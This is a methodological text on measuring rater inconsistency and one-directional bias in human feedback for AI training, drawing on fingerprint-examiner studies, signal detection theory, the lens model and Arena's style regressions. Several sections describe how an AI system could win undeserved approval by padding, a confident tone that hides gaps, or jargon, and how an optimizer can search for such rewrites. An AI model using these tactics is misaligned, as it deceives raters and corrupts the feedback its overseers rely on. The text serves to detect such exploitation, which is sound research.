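Opposite shifts may do little harm if a developer pools everyone's verdicts, but they matter more if a system can adapt its tone to each user.

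### Retesting only the approved items

Developers may want to retest only the answers that raters approved, since those are the ones they plan to use in training. But then every verdict that changes must change from approval to disapproval. Suppose that raters see 400 approved answers again unchanged and 80 lose their approval, while another 400 are rewritten in a plainer tone and 96 lose theirs. McNemar's test gives a chi-squared of 96 for the rewritten answers and 80 for the unchanged ones, so the large value for the rewritten answers is not by itself evidence that raters dislike a plain tone. Developers should instead compare the two rates of lost approval, 24% and 20%, and that difference is not significant.

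This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because luck contributed to the first. It also explains why the fingerprint examiners whom Ulery and colleagues tested repeated so few of their wrong exclusions, and none of their four wrong matches, although nobody had told them about their mistakes. If their laboratories had run a training course between the two tests and then retested only the errors, the course would have looked very effective.

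A researcher who needs to study approved answers can use the old verdicts to select them, then collect one new verdict on the plain version of each answer and one on the confident version, in random order. Any luck in the old verdicts then affects both new ones equally.

### Testing many features

If researchers test 20 features that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Researchers who pick out the largest of the 20 estimates also face the optimizer's curse. With 400 repeats per feature and a flip rate of 20%, the largest net shift will average about 4 points, even though every true shift is zero.

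The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 features, each test must reach the 0.25% level, which requires a chi-squared of 9.1 instead of 3.84. The tone effect in the worked example would still pass easily, but keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real shift would take almost twice as many repeats for each feature. It takes fewer ratings to screen all 20 features in a small study and then test the two or three most promising ones with new pairs and new raters. The second study also gives an unbiased estimate of the size of those effects.

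### A moved criterion or a worse judge

A feature can change verdicts by making raters more willing to approve everything or by making it harder for them to tell good answers from bad ones. Signal detection theory, which perception researchers developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two effects.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of its quality, and that she approves it if the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Good answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap. Two numbers describe her verdicts:

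- d′ = z(share of good answers approved) − z(share of bad answers approved)
- c = −½ × (z(share of good answers approved) + z(share of bad answers approved))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. d′ measures how well the rater tells good from bad, and c measures how strict she is, with negative values for a lenient rater.

The table shows four possible results for a rater who judges equal numbers of good and bad answers. The net shift is the change in her overall approval rate compared with the plain version.

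| Version | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | d′ | c | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | – |
| Altered: criterion moves | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | +12 points |
| Altered: ability falls | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered: bad answers benefit | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | +17 points |

If a confident tone moves the rater's criterion, she still ranks the answers equally well, and her accuracy falls only from 84% to 81%. A 12-point shift would therefore be hard to detect from accuracy alone.

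Dense jargon might have the second effect, because the rater can no longer follow either the good answers or the bad ones. The net shift is zero only because half of the answers are good. If 80% were bad, the same loss of ability to judge them would raise the overall approval rate by 9 points. A system that mostly gives bad answers can therefore gain approval by making them hard to judge, even if raters don't prefer jargon.

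The pattern in the last row could arise if a confident tone hides gaps in bad answers but doesn't make good ones look better. Raters would then be less able to tell good answers from bad and would also apply a more lenient criterion. Together, these changes produce the largest shift in the table.

The theory can't distinguish a lower criterion from an impression of every answer that has improved by the same amount, because both produce the same verdicts. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since a system gains the same approval either way. A more serious limitation is that someone has to establish which answers are good. The estimates also require a fair amount of data. With 200 good and 200 bad answers, a d′ of 2 has a standard error of about 0.15.

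Moving the criterion changes verdicts only on answers whose impressions fall between its old and new positions. Busey and Dror describe a consistent result from an experiment in which students saw emotionally charged or neutral photographs before comparing fingerprints. The emotional photographs affected decisions on ambiguous pairs but had little effect on clear matches and clear non-matches. A study may therefore miss a shift if it uses only clear items, and will overstate how often the shift occurs in ordinary work if it uses only close calls.

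Criteria can also shift gradually. Busey and Dror suggest that fingerprint examiners who gain experience with difficult prints may become comfortable declaring matches on less evidence. They recommend regular feedback on prints of known origin to keep the criterion from shifting too far.

### Fingerprint examiners and misleading context

In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five experienced examiners that used this mistake. For each examiner, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months, but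 did not know when. A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair, claimed it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked for a judgment based only on the prints.

Four of the five changed their decision. Three declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide.

Since all five examiners had originally declared a match, their decisions could change in only one direction. None of them judged an old pair without the story, so the study has no baseline of its own. Ulery and colleagues provide a rough one. Their examiners changed 10.9% of their identifications after seven months, without any misleading context. At that rate, four or more of five examiners would change their decisions by chance in about one in 1,500 such studies. Even at the 31% rate for identifications that examiners had called difficult, the probability is only 3.5%. The kind of change also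 suggests something other than chance, because most changed decisions in the study by Ulery and colleagues became inconclusive, whereas three of these four became definite non-matches.

Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the two studies used different examiners, prints and delays. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for a result of four out of five is 28% to 99%. If true, the story would have been excellent evidence against a match, so the examiners who changed their minds may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a false premise. They had, however, been asked to ignore it. Because the story was unusually strong, the result tells us little about weaker influences, such as tone.

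Dror and Charlton published a second, better-designed study the same year. Six examiners judged 48 pairs from their own old cases. They had originally declared half of the pairs matches and half non-matches. Some pairs came with misleading context, such as news of a confession, and others had none, as a control. The examiners changed six decisions, and four of the six examiners changed at least one.

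These results are close to what noise alone would produce. At the baseline rates that Ulery and colleagues found for prints from the same finger and from different fingers, examiners would change about six of 48 decisions. If each examiner judged eight pairs, about 64% of examiners, or roughly four out of six, would change at least one decision. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, put examiners' consistency without added context at 89%, which is also close to the rates Ulery and colleagues found. In their abstract, they give this as 89% of the experts, but no number of experts out of six gives that percentage, so it presumably refers to decisions.

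The control pairs are meant to show how many of the six changes were due to context. Busey and Dror report that some changes occurred in the control condition, so at most five of the six came with misleading context. If half of the 48 pairs had such context, even a five-to-one split would not be significant (p = 0.19 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers), and a four-to-two split could easily arise by chance (p = 0.67).

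The direction of the changes can't settle the question either. The researchers chose context that might lead examiners to contradict their earlier decision, so a complete reversal would agree with the context whether or not the context had caused it. They could have avoided this by assigning the context at random, so that half of the old matches and half of the old non-matches came with incriminating information and the rest with exonerating information.

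AAAS cites both studies and Dror and Rosenthal's analysis as evidence that examiners are less likely to report a match when they hear that a suspect has a solid alibi. But the first study used the Madrid story rather than an alibi, and the second had too few changed decisions to show an effect of context. AAAS also bases its main recommendation, to keep irrelevant case information from examiners, on a much larger psychological literature and on errors in real cases.

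A study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flip rate from 10% to 20% would need about 200 pairs with misleading context and 200 without. If each examiner judged eight pairs, that would take 50 examiners instead of six.

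## Finding out whether an AI system could produce the shift

A net shift shows that something changes raters' verdicts, but an AI system can exploit the shift only if the cause is something it can put in its answers. Researchers can test this by looking for features that predict verdicts, comparing raters' standards with the truth, and having an optimizer search for answers that win undeserved approval.

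### Five conditions

A shift in one direction is an exploitable error if it meets five conditions:

- It depends on a feature of the output.
- A system can supply that feature.
- The feature does not deserve the credit it gets.
- The effect recurs in new raters.
- The effect is large compared with typical differences in quality.

Suppose one study finds that padding an answer with restatements raises its score by 6 points out of 100, and another finds that raters score everything 6 points higher before noon. Both effects recur with new raters.

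| Condition | Length (padding) | Time of day |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of the output | Yes | No, it depends on when the rater works |
| A system can supply it | Yes | No |
| Does not deserve the credit | Yes, restatements add no information | Yes, answers are no better in the morning |
| Recurs in new raters | Yes | Yes |
| Large compared with quality | Yes | Yes |

For the last condition, suppose the quality of a system's answers to the same question follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. Two random answers then differ by less than 6 points about 40% of the time. In those cases, a 6-point boost from padding would put the worse answer ahead, if raters otherwise scored quality exactly. A 0.6-point boost would put the worse answer ahead in only 4% of all pairs.

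Whether an AI system could exploit the morning effect depends on what it controls. An agent that chooses when to send its report could do so. Whether training picks up a feature also depends on how often the system already produces it and whether the feature tends to come with good answers, as "Which rater errors an optimizer can use" explains.

### The noise ceiling

Researchers can look for candidate features by training a program to predict verdicts from properties such as length, tone and formatting. To judge the predictions, they need the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any predictor could reach given the raters' inconsistency.

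Suppose a rater makes her usual choice with probability p = 0.8 on every pair of answers. If a predictor names her usual choice with probability s, then

accuracy = 0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6 × s

Accuracy is highest when s = 1, at 80%. The rater's own earlier verdict is 68% accurate, because it matches her usual choice only 80% of the time.

Nobody observes p directly, but repeats give the flip rate f. If all pairs are alike,

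ceiling = (1 + √(1 − 2f)) / 2

A flip rate of 32% gives a ceiling of 80% if it is the same for every pair. If it varies between pairs, the ceiling can be as low as 68%, as "Estimating how much of the variance is occasion noise" explains.

The ceiling also depends on whether the predictor's input identifies the rater. If it doesn't, lasting differences between raters are as unpredictable as occasion noise. The formula still works if f is the rate at which two raters disagree, so a disagreement rate of 40% gives a ceiling of 72%.

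Suppose a program that uses only the length and formatting of the answers predicts 65% of the rater's choices. Guessing would get 50%, so with a ceiling of 80%, the program gets 15 of a possible 30 points above chance. If the ceiling is really 70%, it gets 15 of 20, and length and formatting account for most of what is predictable about her choices. The researchers should test the program on raters whose choices were not used to build it, because an optimizer gains little in the long run from the quirks of the people in one study.

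Ratings can contain an exploitable error even when they are hard to predict. Suppose a phrase appears in one of the two answers in only 1% of pairs, but the answer with the phrase wins 90% of the time. Knowing about the phrase raises a predictor's accuracy from 50% to 50.4%. But if the phrase itself causes the preference, a system that used it in every answer would win 90% of its comparisons with systems that never did.

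*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well features that people could interpret predicted human preferences in seven datasets. A predictor using these features reached an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text, used as a stand-in for the best achievable score, reached 0.766. The features therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

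A reward model may itself fall short of the true ceiling. Finding that ceiling requires repeated verdicts, which many preference datasets lack. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page about a dataset of votes on AI answers, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs.

### The lens model

A predictor of verdicts does not show whether the rater is right to favor the features it uses. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, adds the truth to the analysis. It treats both the judgments and the truth as weighted sums of the same cues, such as an answer's accuracy and length, plus whatever the cues leave unexplained. Tucker (1964) put the model into an equation:

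achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))

- Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Re is predictability, the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums.
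- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the judgments that the cues leave unexplained.

Suppose that accuracy and length are uncorrelated and that all variables have a standard deviation of 1. True quality depends on accuracy with a weight of 0.8 and not at all on length, and C is zero. Two raters could then have the same achievement for different reasons:

| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
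| Weight on accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weight on length | 0.5 | 0 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Matching (G) | 0.77 | 1 |
| Achievement | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Achievement if perfectly consistent | 0.61 | 0.80 |

A system can raise the score Ana gives by half a standard deviation just by making an answer one standard deviation longer, even though she looks more reliable than Beth. Beth's errors are larger but have no pattern the system could exploit. If her errors are independent from one occasion to the next, averaging her verdicts would bring her achievement close to 0.80, while averaging Ana's could not raise hers above 0.61.

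Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 papers. Participants had made almost 320,000 judgments in 259 task environments, such as predicting rain or a job candidate's success. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 environments.) The averages were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 |
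| Matching (G) | 0.81 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 |
| C | 0.05 |

Replacing each judge with the weighted sum that best predicted her judgments would have raised average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64, because a formula applies the same weights every time. If the judges had used the right weights but been just as inconsistent, average achievement would have been roughly 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.63. On average, then, inconsistency and wrong weights reduced these judges' accuracy by about the same amount. A reward model similarly removes much of the raters' inconsistency but keeps their wrong weights.

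Matching was worse in environments with more than three cues (0.71, compared with 0.88 in the others), and an AI-written answer has far more than three features. Environments where judges were more consistent also tended to have better matching, with a correlation of 0.42. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. These figures are based on averages across environments, so the correlation across individual judges could differ.

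*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier meta-analyses for failing to correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in study design. A noisy measure of the truth makes judges look less accurate than they are. If that measure has a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed achievement of 0.55 would rise to 0.55 / √0.8 = 0.61 with an exact measure.

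"Consistency" in the lens model (Rs) measures how well the chosen cues predict a rater's scores, not whether she gives the same verdict twice. A rater who always rewards humor will have a low Rs if humor is not among the cues, even if she never changes her mind. Having her rate the same items again shows whether her verdicts are repeatable. Suppose Ana's Rs is 0.78 with accuracy and length as the cues, and her scores on two occasions have a correlation of 0.80. Then 80% of the variance in her scores is repeatable, but the cues explain only 0.78² = 61%. The other 19% comes from lasting preferences that the researchers have not identified, and some of these may be exploitable.

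High matching can also mislead. If accuracy and length correlate at 0.9 in the answers under study, a rater who looks only at length has a G of 0.9. An optimizer that adds length without accuracy breaks the correlation, and her verdicts become worthless as a measure of accuracy.

### Regressions of preferences on style

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. It ranks the systems with the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each system a strength and predicts each vote from the difference in strength. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that started the site added style to the regression:

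log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (coefficient × style difference)

LMSYS calculated the difference in each style feature as (A − B) / (A + B), then normalized it. Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) have a length difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a difference of 0.33.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added emojis and emotional tone. The coefficients for length and formatting hardly changed:

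| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival, relative to their combined length, wins about 56% of votes between equally strong systems. On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, that advantage equals about 41 points. A sample ranking in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, puts the first and tenth systems 63 points apart. The effect of length is therefore large enough to matter when developers compare leading systems, even though it changes only about one vote in 16.

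Adjusting for style in 2024 moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But a feature's coefficient in the regression may differ from the effect of changing that feature, because features tend to occur together. LMSYS's coefficient for lists was 0.111 without length in the regression and 0.031 with it. Similarly, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in LMArena's data, but the coefficients for tone were small after adjusting for length, formatting and the systems' strength.

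Arena has continued to change its method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it stopped adjusting for style in its ranking of search systems in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it added terms for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, which interrupts a user's conversation with a single system. Users favored the answer on the left, which no system can exploit if Arena assigns positions at random. They also favored systems made by the same company as the system that wrote the earlier answers. A system can't change which company made it, but if users favor these systems because they like a consistent style, it could learn to imitate the earlier answers.

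Some exploitable features, such as loading time, are outside the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. A developer can make a system respond faster, but users who value speed are not making an error when they reward it.

These regressions can find only the features that someone thought to include. Movva and colleagues instead found features automatically. They trained a small neural network to pick out recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then used these features to predict people's choices, controlling for length, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

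On Arena, formatting such as headings and lists raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. Many of these refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. A reward model trained on the votes scored only 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Its score rose to 46.2% after Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The reward model had evidently learned the preference against refusals. Whether that preference is an error depends on the standard used to judge it, since the users were given the responses they requested.

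The same feature can have opposite effects on different raters. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paid raters' choices between answers from AI assistants. In Community Alignment, another dataset, raters generally disliked paragraphs where a bulleted list was possible, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A system trained on one group's verdicts may therefore gain nothing with another group, which is why the fourth condition requires testing the system on new raters.

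### When a feature is a fair sign of quality

Raters may prefer longer answers because longer answers tend to be better. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and more useful. If such explanations are common, adjusting for length takes away credit that good answers deserve. A regression on existing votes can't show whether raters prefer the length or the quality, because it includes no independent measure of quality.

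Researchers could vary the feature while holding the content fixed, using the design in "Testing whether verdicts shift in one direction". For example, they could ask raters to choose between an answer and a padded version that makes the same claims. If the padded version wins 58% of the time, padding has raised its win rate 8 points above an even split without improving the content. LMSYS planned randomized trials of this kind in 2024.

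Such an experiment tests only the kind of padding that the researchers added. A system might lengthen its answers with irrelevant facts or false claims, and raters might reward those more or less than restatements. Researchers also can't vary some features while holding the content fixed. For example, they can't turn an answer into a refusal without removing the answer.

For those features, researchers can compare ordinary verdicts with slower, better-informed ones. Suppose the longer answer wins 62% of pairs when ordinary raters choose, but 55% when experts look up every claim and take as long as they need. Ordinary raters then favor the longer answer by 12 points over an even split, of which 5 are justified and 7 are not. This method works for any feature, but it assumes that the experts do not share the error. If they also favor answers just for being long, the unjustified part is larger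 than 7 points.

A feature that deserves credit today may stop deserving it once a system is optimized to produce it. If long answers are better because they include the reasoning, rewarding length makes sense until a system learns to write long answers without it. So the third condition concerns the answers a system would write to gain approval, which may be very different from those raters have seen so far.

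As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause raters' choices. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The subject was irrelevant to the prompts, and the raters probably disliked the digression. Hostility to the subject is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the raters were in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices might still score answers lower whenever they mention sustainability, even when the user asked about it. An optimizer would then exploit an error made by the reward model, not by the raters.

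### Searching for answers that win undeserved approval

Researchers can train an optimizer against a model of human choices and then test whether the strategies it learns work on people, instead of testing features one at a time. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in three experiments in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In the simplest, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

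The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played the game earlier. They then trained the program against this network to steer the network's choices towards one of the two squares, the target. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The program mostly placed the target's rewards where a player was likely to find them, and the other square's rewards where the player was unlikely to look.

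The network itself chose the target 76.4% of the time, which is 26.4 points above an even split. The people's 70% is 20 points above, so about three quarters of the effect carried over to them. The even split is an assumption, since these 157 people had no control group whose rewards were placed at random. The program also controlled people's rewards, which an AI system that only writes answers does not, so the 70% is weak evidence of how far such a system could shift raters' verdicts.

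The same procedure can test raters of AI answers. A developer trains a reward model on one group's verdicts, then has a system rewrite each of 400 answers 64 times without changing the answer's claims. For each answer, the developer keeps the rewrite that the reward model scores highest. New raters compare it with another, randomly picked rewrite of the same answer. Experts check that the claims are still the same.

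Suppose the reward model predicts that the selected rewrites will win 75% of these comparisons, but they win 60% (95% interval 55% to 65%, if the comparisons are independent). The search has found an exploitable error in the raters that lifts the win rate about 10 points above 50%. The other 15 points of the predicted advantage come from errors in the reward model that don't sway the raters. Both kinds of error matter to a developer who trains a system with that reward model, but collecting better judgments from people would directly address only the raters' error.

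Developers already have large models of human judgments to optimize against. In July 2026, Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* that it had begun ranking AI systems with reward models based on millions of users' preferences.

If the selected rewrites win only half the time, the raters may still have exploitable errors. The reward model may not have learned them, or the system may never have produced a feature that triggers them in its 64 attempts at each answer. If only 1% of its rewrites contained the phrase that wins 90% of the time, about half of the answers (0.99⁶⁴ = 53%) would have no rewrite with that phrase.

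## Deciding how much inconsistency is a warning sign

A researcher who measures a flip rate of 35% can better judge whether it is too high by comparing it with the rate the same measurement produced when nothing had changed. No fixed threshold will work, because the flip rate depends heavily on how similar the answers are, and a misleading feature can even make raters more consistent.

### Why no fixed flip rate signals exploitation

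The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to rank AI systems, can also describe one rater's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model each user's comparisons separately in this way. The model predicts a choice from the gap in quality between two answers:

probability of choosing the better answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If two answers differ in quality by 1.5 logits (units of log-odds), a rater chooses the better one 82% of the time. If her choices on two occasions are independent, she reverses her choice on 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 30% of identical repeats.

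Suppose the developer's systems improve until the typical gap between two answers is only 0.5 logits. The rater now chooses the better answer 62% of the time and reverses her choice on 47% of repeats, even though she is as careful as before and no system has exploited her.

Now suppose the worse answer has a misleading feature, such as an unjustified confident tone, that is worth some number of logits to her:

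| Quality gap | Logits added to the worse answer | Chooses the better answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 18% | 30% |

The flip rate depends on how strongly the rater prefers one answer, not on whether she prefers the right one. When the feature adds 3 logits to the worse answer of a close pair, she almost always chooses that answer, and her flip rate falls from 47% to 14%. In the last row, the feature reverses her preference without changing her flip rate.

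The problem appears when the repeat is altered so that the worse answer of the close pair has the feature in only one of the two showings. The rater then flips towards the feature on 58% of repeats and away from it on 3%, a net shift of 55 percentage points.

Fixed minimums for intraclass correlations have the same weakness. In the worked example in "Estimating how much of the variance is occasion noise", the same rater would meet a minimum of 0.7 on the original answers (0.80) but miss it on the more similar ones (0.68).

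NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, adjusts its standards for rater agreement to the item being scored. In its National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), two raters should agree on nearly 100% of pupils' written responses to a simple two-point mathematics item, but 60% agreement is acceptable for a complex six-point writing item. When raters score old responses again in a later assessment, their agreement rate should be within 8% of the earlier rate for items with two or three points and within 10% for items with four to six.

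### The repeatability coefficient

For scores, the simplest limit is the repeatability coefficient, the difference that 95% of identical repeats should stay within:

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × standard deviation of the difference between two identical repeats

The repeatability coefficient is 2.77 times the standard deviation of a single score's occasion noise, or equivalently 1.96 times the standard deviation of the difference between repeats. In the worked example, about 24% of repeats differed by at least 15 points, and the difference had a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so the coefficient is 1.96 × 12.6, or about 25 points.

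A hospital study, *Non-invasive stroke volume measurement and passive leg raising predict volume responsiveness*, shows how to check a cut-off against ordinary variation. The researchers treated a 15% change in stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, as significant. They then compared two readings from each patient, expecting no change between them. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of such differences, were −10.9% and +13.9%. The 15% cut-off was therefore just outside the range of ordinary variation.

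The coefficient assumes that the noise is about the same across the scale. Scores near 0 or 100 have less room to vary, so a single limit may be too wide for very good answers and too narrow for average ones. Raters' scores need the same two checks that *Bloch–Siegert B1-Mapping Improves Accuracy and Precision of Longitudinal Relaxation Measurements*, a study of breast scans, used. It tested whether the size of the differences was related to the average measurement and whether the average difference was zero.

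Developers should also calculate the limit from repeat ratings collected under the same conditions as the scores they are checking. *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography*, a study of eye measurements, follows an international standard that defines repeatability with the operator, equipment, environment and elapsed time held constant. A limit calculated from repeats within one session will be too narrow for scores given two weeks apart.

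Even when nothing is wrong, about 5% of identical repeats will exceed the limit, or 60 of 1,200. A single large difference is a reason to look at the item, while a share well above 5% suggests that something has changed. The limit is also an estimate, and with 100 repeats, the 95% interval around a coefficient of 25 runs from about 22 to 29.

The coefficient is a poor test for a small shift that affects every answer. If a confident tone adds 10 points to every score, only about 12% of altered repeats will differ by more than 25 points. The limit for the average difference across n repeats should be 25 / √n. For 100 repeats, that is 2.5 points, so an average shift of 10 points would be far outside it.

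### Control limits across model versions

Choices between two answers need a different kind of limit. Factories decide whether a process has changed by using control limits, usually set three standard errors above and below the normal level. A developer can set the same limits for the flip rate and net shift of each new model version.

Suppose that earlier versions have established a baseline flip rate of 20%, and that raters judge 400 identical repeats for each new version:

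| Measure | Normal level | Standard error | Control limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 2.0 points | 14% to 26% |
| Net shift | 0 | √(0.20 / 400) = 2.2 points | −6.7 to +6.7 points |

The limits for the net shift also work for altered repeats with a similar flip rate, if the feature previously had no effect. If an earlier version already showed a net shift, the developer can set limits around that value to check whether the shift has grown. A net shift of three standard errors corresponds to a chi-squared of 9 in McNemar's test.

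These limits apply only if the repeats are independent and the baseline is known precisely. If each rater supplies 20 repeats and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the standard error of the flip rate rises to 2.8 percentage points and the limits widen to 12% and 28%. If the baseline comes from a single earlier study of the same size, the limits should be about 1.4 times as far from it.

NAEP uses much narrower limits. When raters score responses a second time, NAEP divides the average difference between the two scores by its standard error, according to NCES's *t statistics*. If the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5, the raters stop scoring until their trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy, usually a discussion of the responses or more training. NCES estimates that this rule causes false alarms about 15% of the time.

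A developer who tested ten model versions with this rule would have an 80% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 3% for limits of three standard errors. But the narrow limits catch more real shifts. If a feature causes a true net shift of 5 points, a study with 400 repeats would detect it about 77% of the time with limits of 1.5 standard errors and only 23% of the time with limits of three. Narrow limits make sense if the developer would respond to an alarm by running a cheap second study, and wide limits make sense if the developer would halt training.

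### Comparing pairs with similar quality gaps

Control limits are misleading if the mix of pairs has changed. Suppose 70% of the pairs from one model version have a quality gap of 1.5 logits, where the expected flip rate is 30%, and the rest have a gap of 0.5 logits, where it is 47%. The overall expected flip rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 47% = 35%. If the proportions are reversed for the next version, the overall rate rises to 42%, even though raters are just as consistent on each kind of pair. Comparing flip rates separately for close and clear pairs removes this effect.

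The gaps must be estimated by someone other than the raters under study. In the close pair with the misleading feature, the raters choose the worse answer 92% of the time. A developer who estimated the gap from their choices would conclude that this answer was better by 2.5 logits and that a flip rate of 14% was normal. Experts who check the answers carefully would call the pair close, which would make the low flip rate a warning sign. The experts don't have to estimate gaps in logits. They only need to sort pairs into close, moderate and clear, so that the developer can measure the usual flip rate for each group on pairs without the feature.

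A developer could also mix the same 100 old pairs into every study, much as NAEP has current raters score responses from an earlier assessment (a procedure called trend scoring). If the flip rate rises on the new pairs but not on the old ones, the new pairs are probably harder to judge. If it rises on both, the raters or instructions have probably changed. New raters are best for this because returning raters may remember the old pairs.

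### A study of inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used to train AI systems do not reflect real preferences. They draw on research into non-attitudes, the answers people give to survey questions when they have no opinion. They propose using consistency to separate non-attitudes from real preferences, and report that inconsistency in two datasets is common and biased in one direction.

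*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 AI systems and rated the answers with a slider. The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show raters the score. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings by 100 crowdworkers of how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

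Neither dataset was designed to repeat items. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity (1 = identical) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pairs of scores | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
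| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the differences. But if differences follow a normal distribution around zero, about 32% of them are larger than one standard deviation, however consistent the raters are. The 35.7% for PluriHarms is therefore close to what the choice of cut-off alone would produce.

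A robustness check supports this explanation. When Ghafouri and colleagues set the cut-off at one standard deviation of each rater's own differences, 31.0% of PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. At two standard deviations, 14.7% were, compared with the 5% expected from normally distributed noise, so some differences are larger than simple noise would explain. However, this check used a wider set of 3,000 pairs with a minimum similarity of only 0.60, so some of the prompts may have deserved different scores.

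**Similar prompts.** The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of similar but not identical prompts. In a later analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request in different words, while those in the other four differed in how harmful they were. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent comparisons, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful, so almost half of the reported inconsistency was in the expected direction.

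On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These rates reflect both sensitivity to wording and occasion noise. Measuring how much each contributed would require identical repeats.

**The average difference in PRISM.** The PRISM figures do not fit together. By definition, the 80.1% of pairs that count as consistent differ by less than 15 points. For the overall average to be 23.7, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least

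(23.7 − 0.801 × 15) / 0.199 = 59 points

on average. But 44 of these 136 pairs have an average difference of only 35 points, so the other 92 would have to average at least 70.

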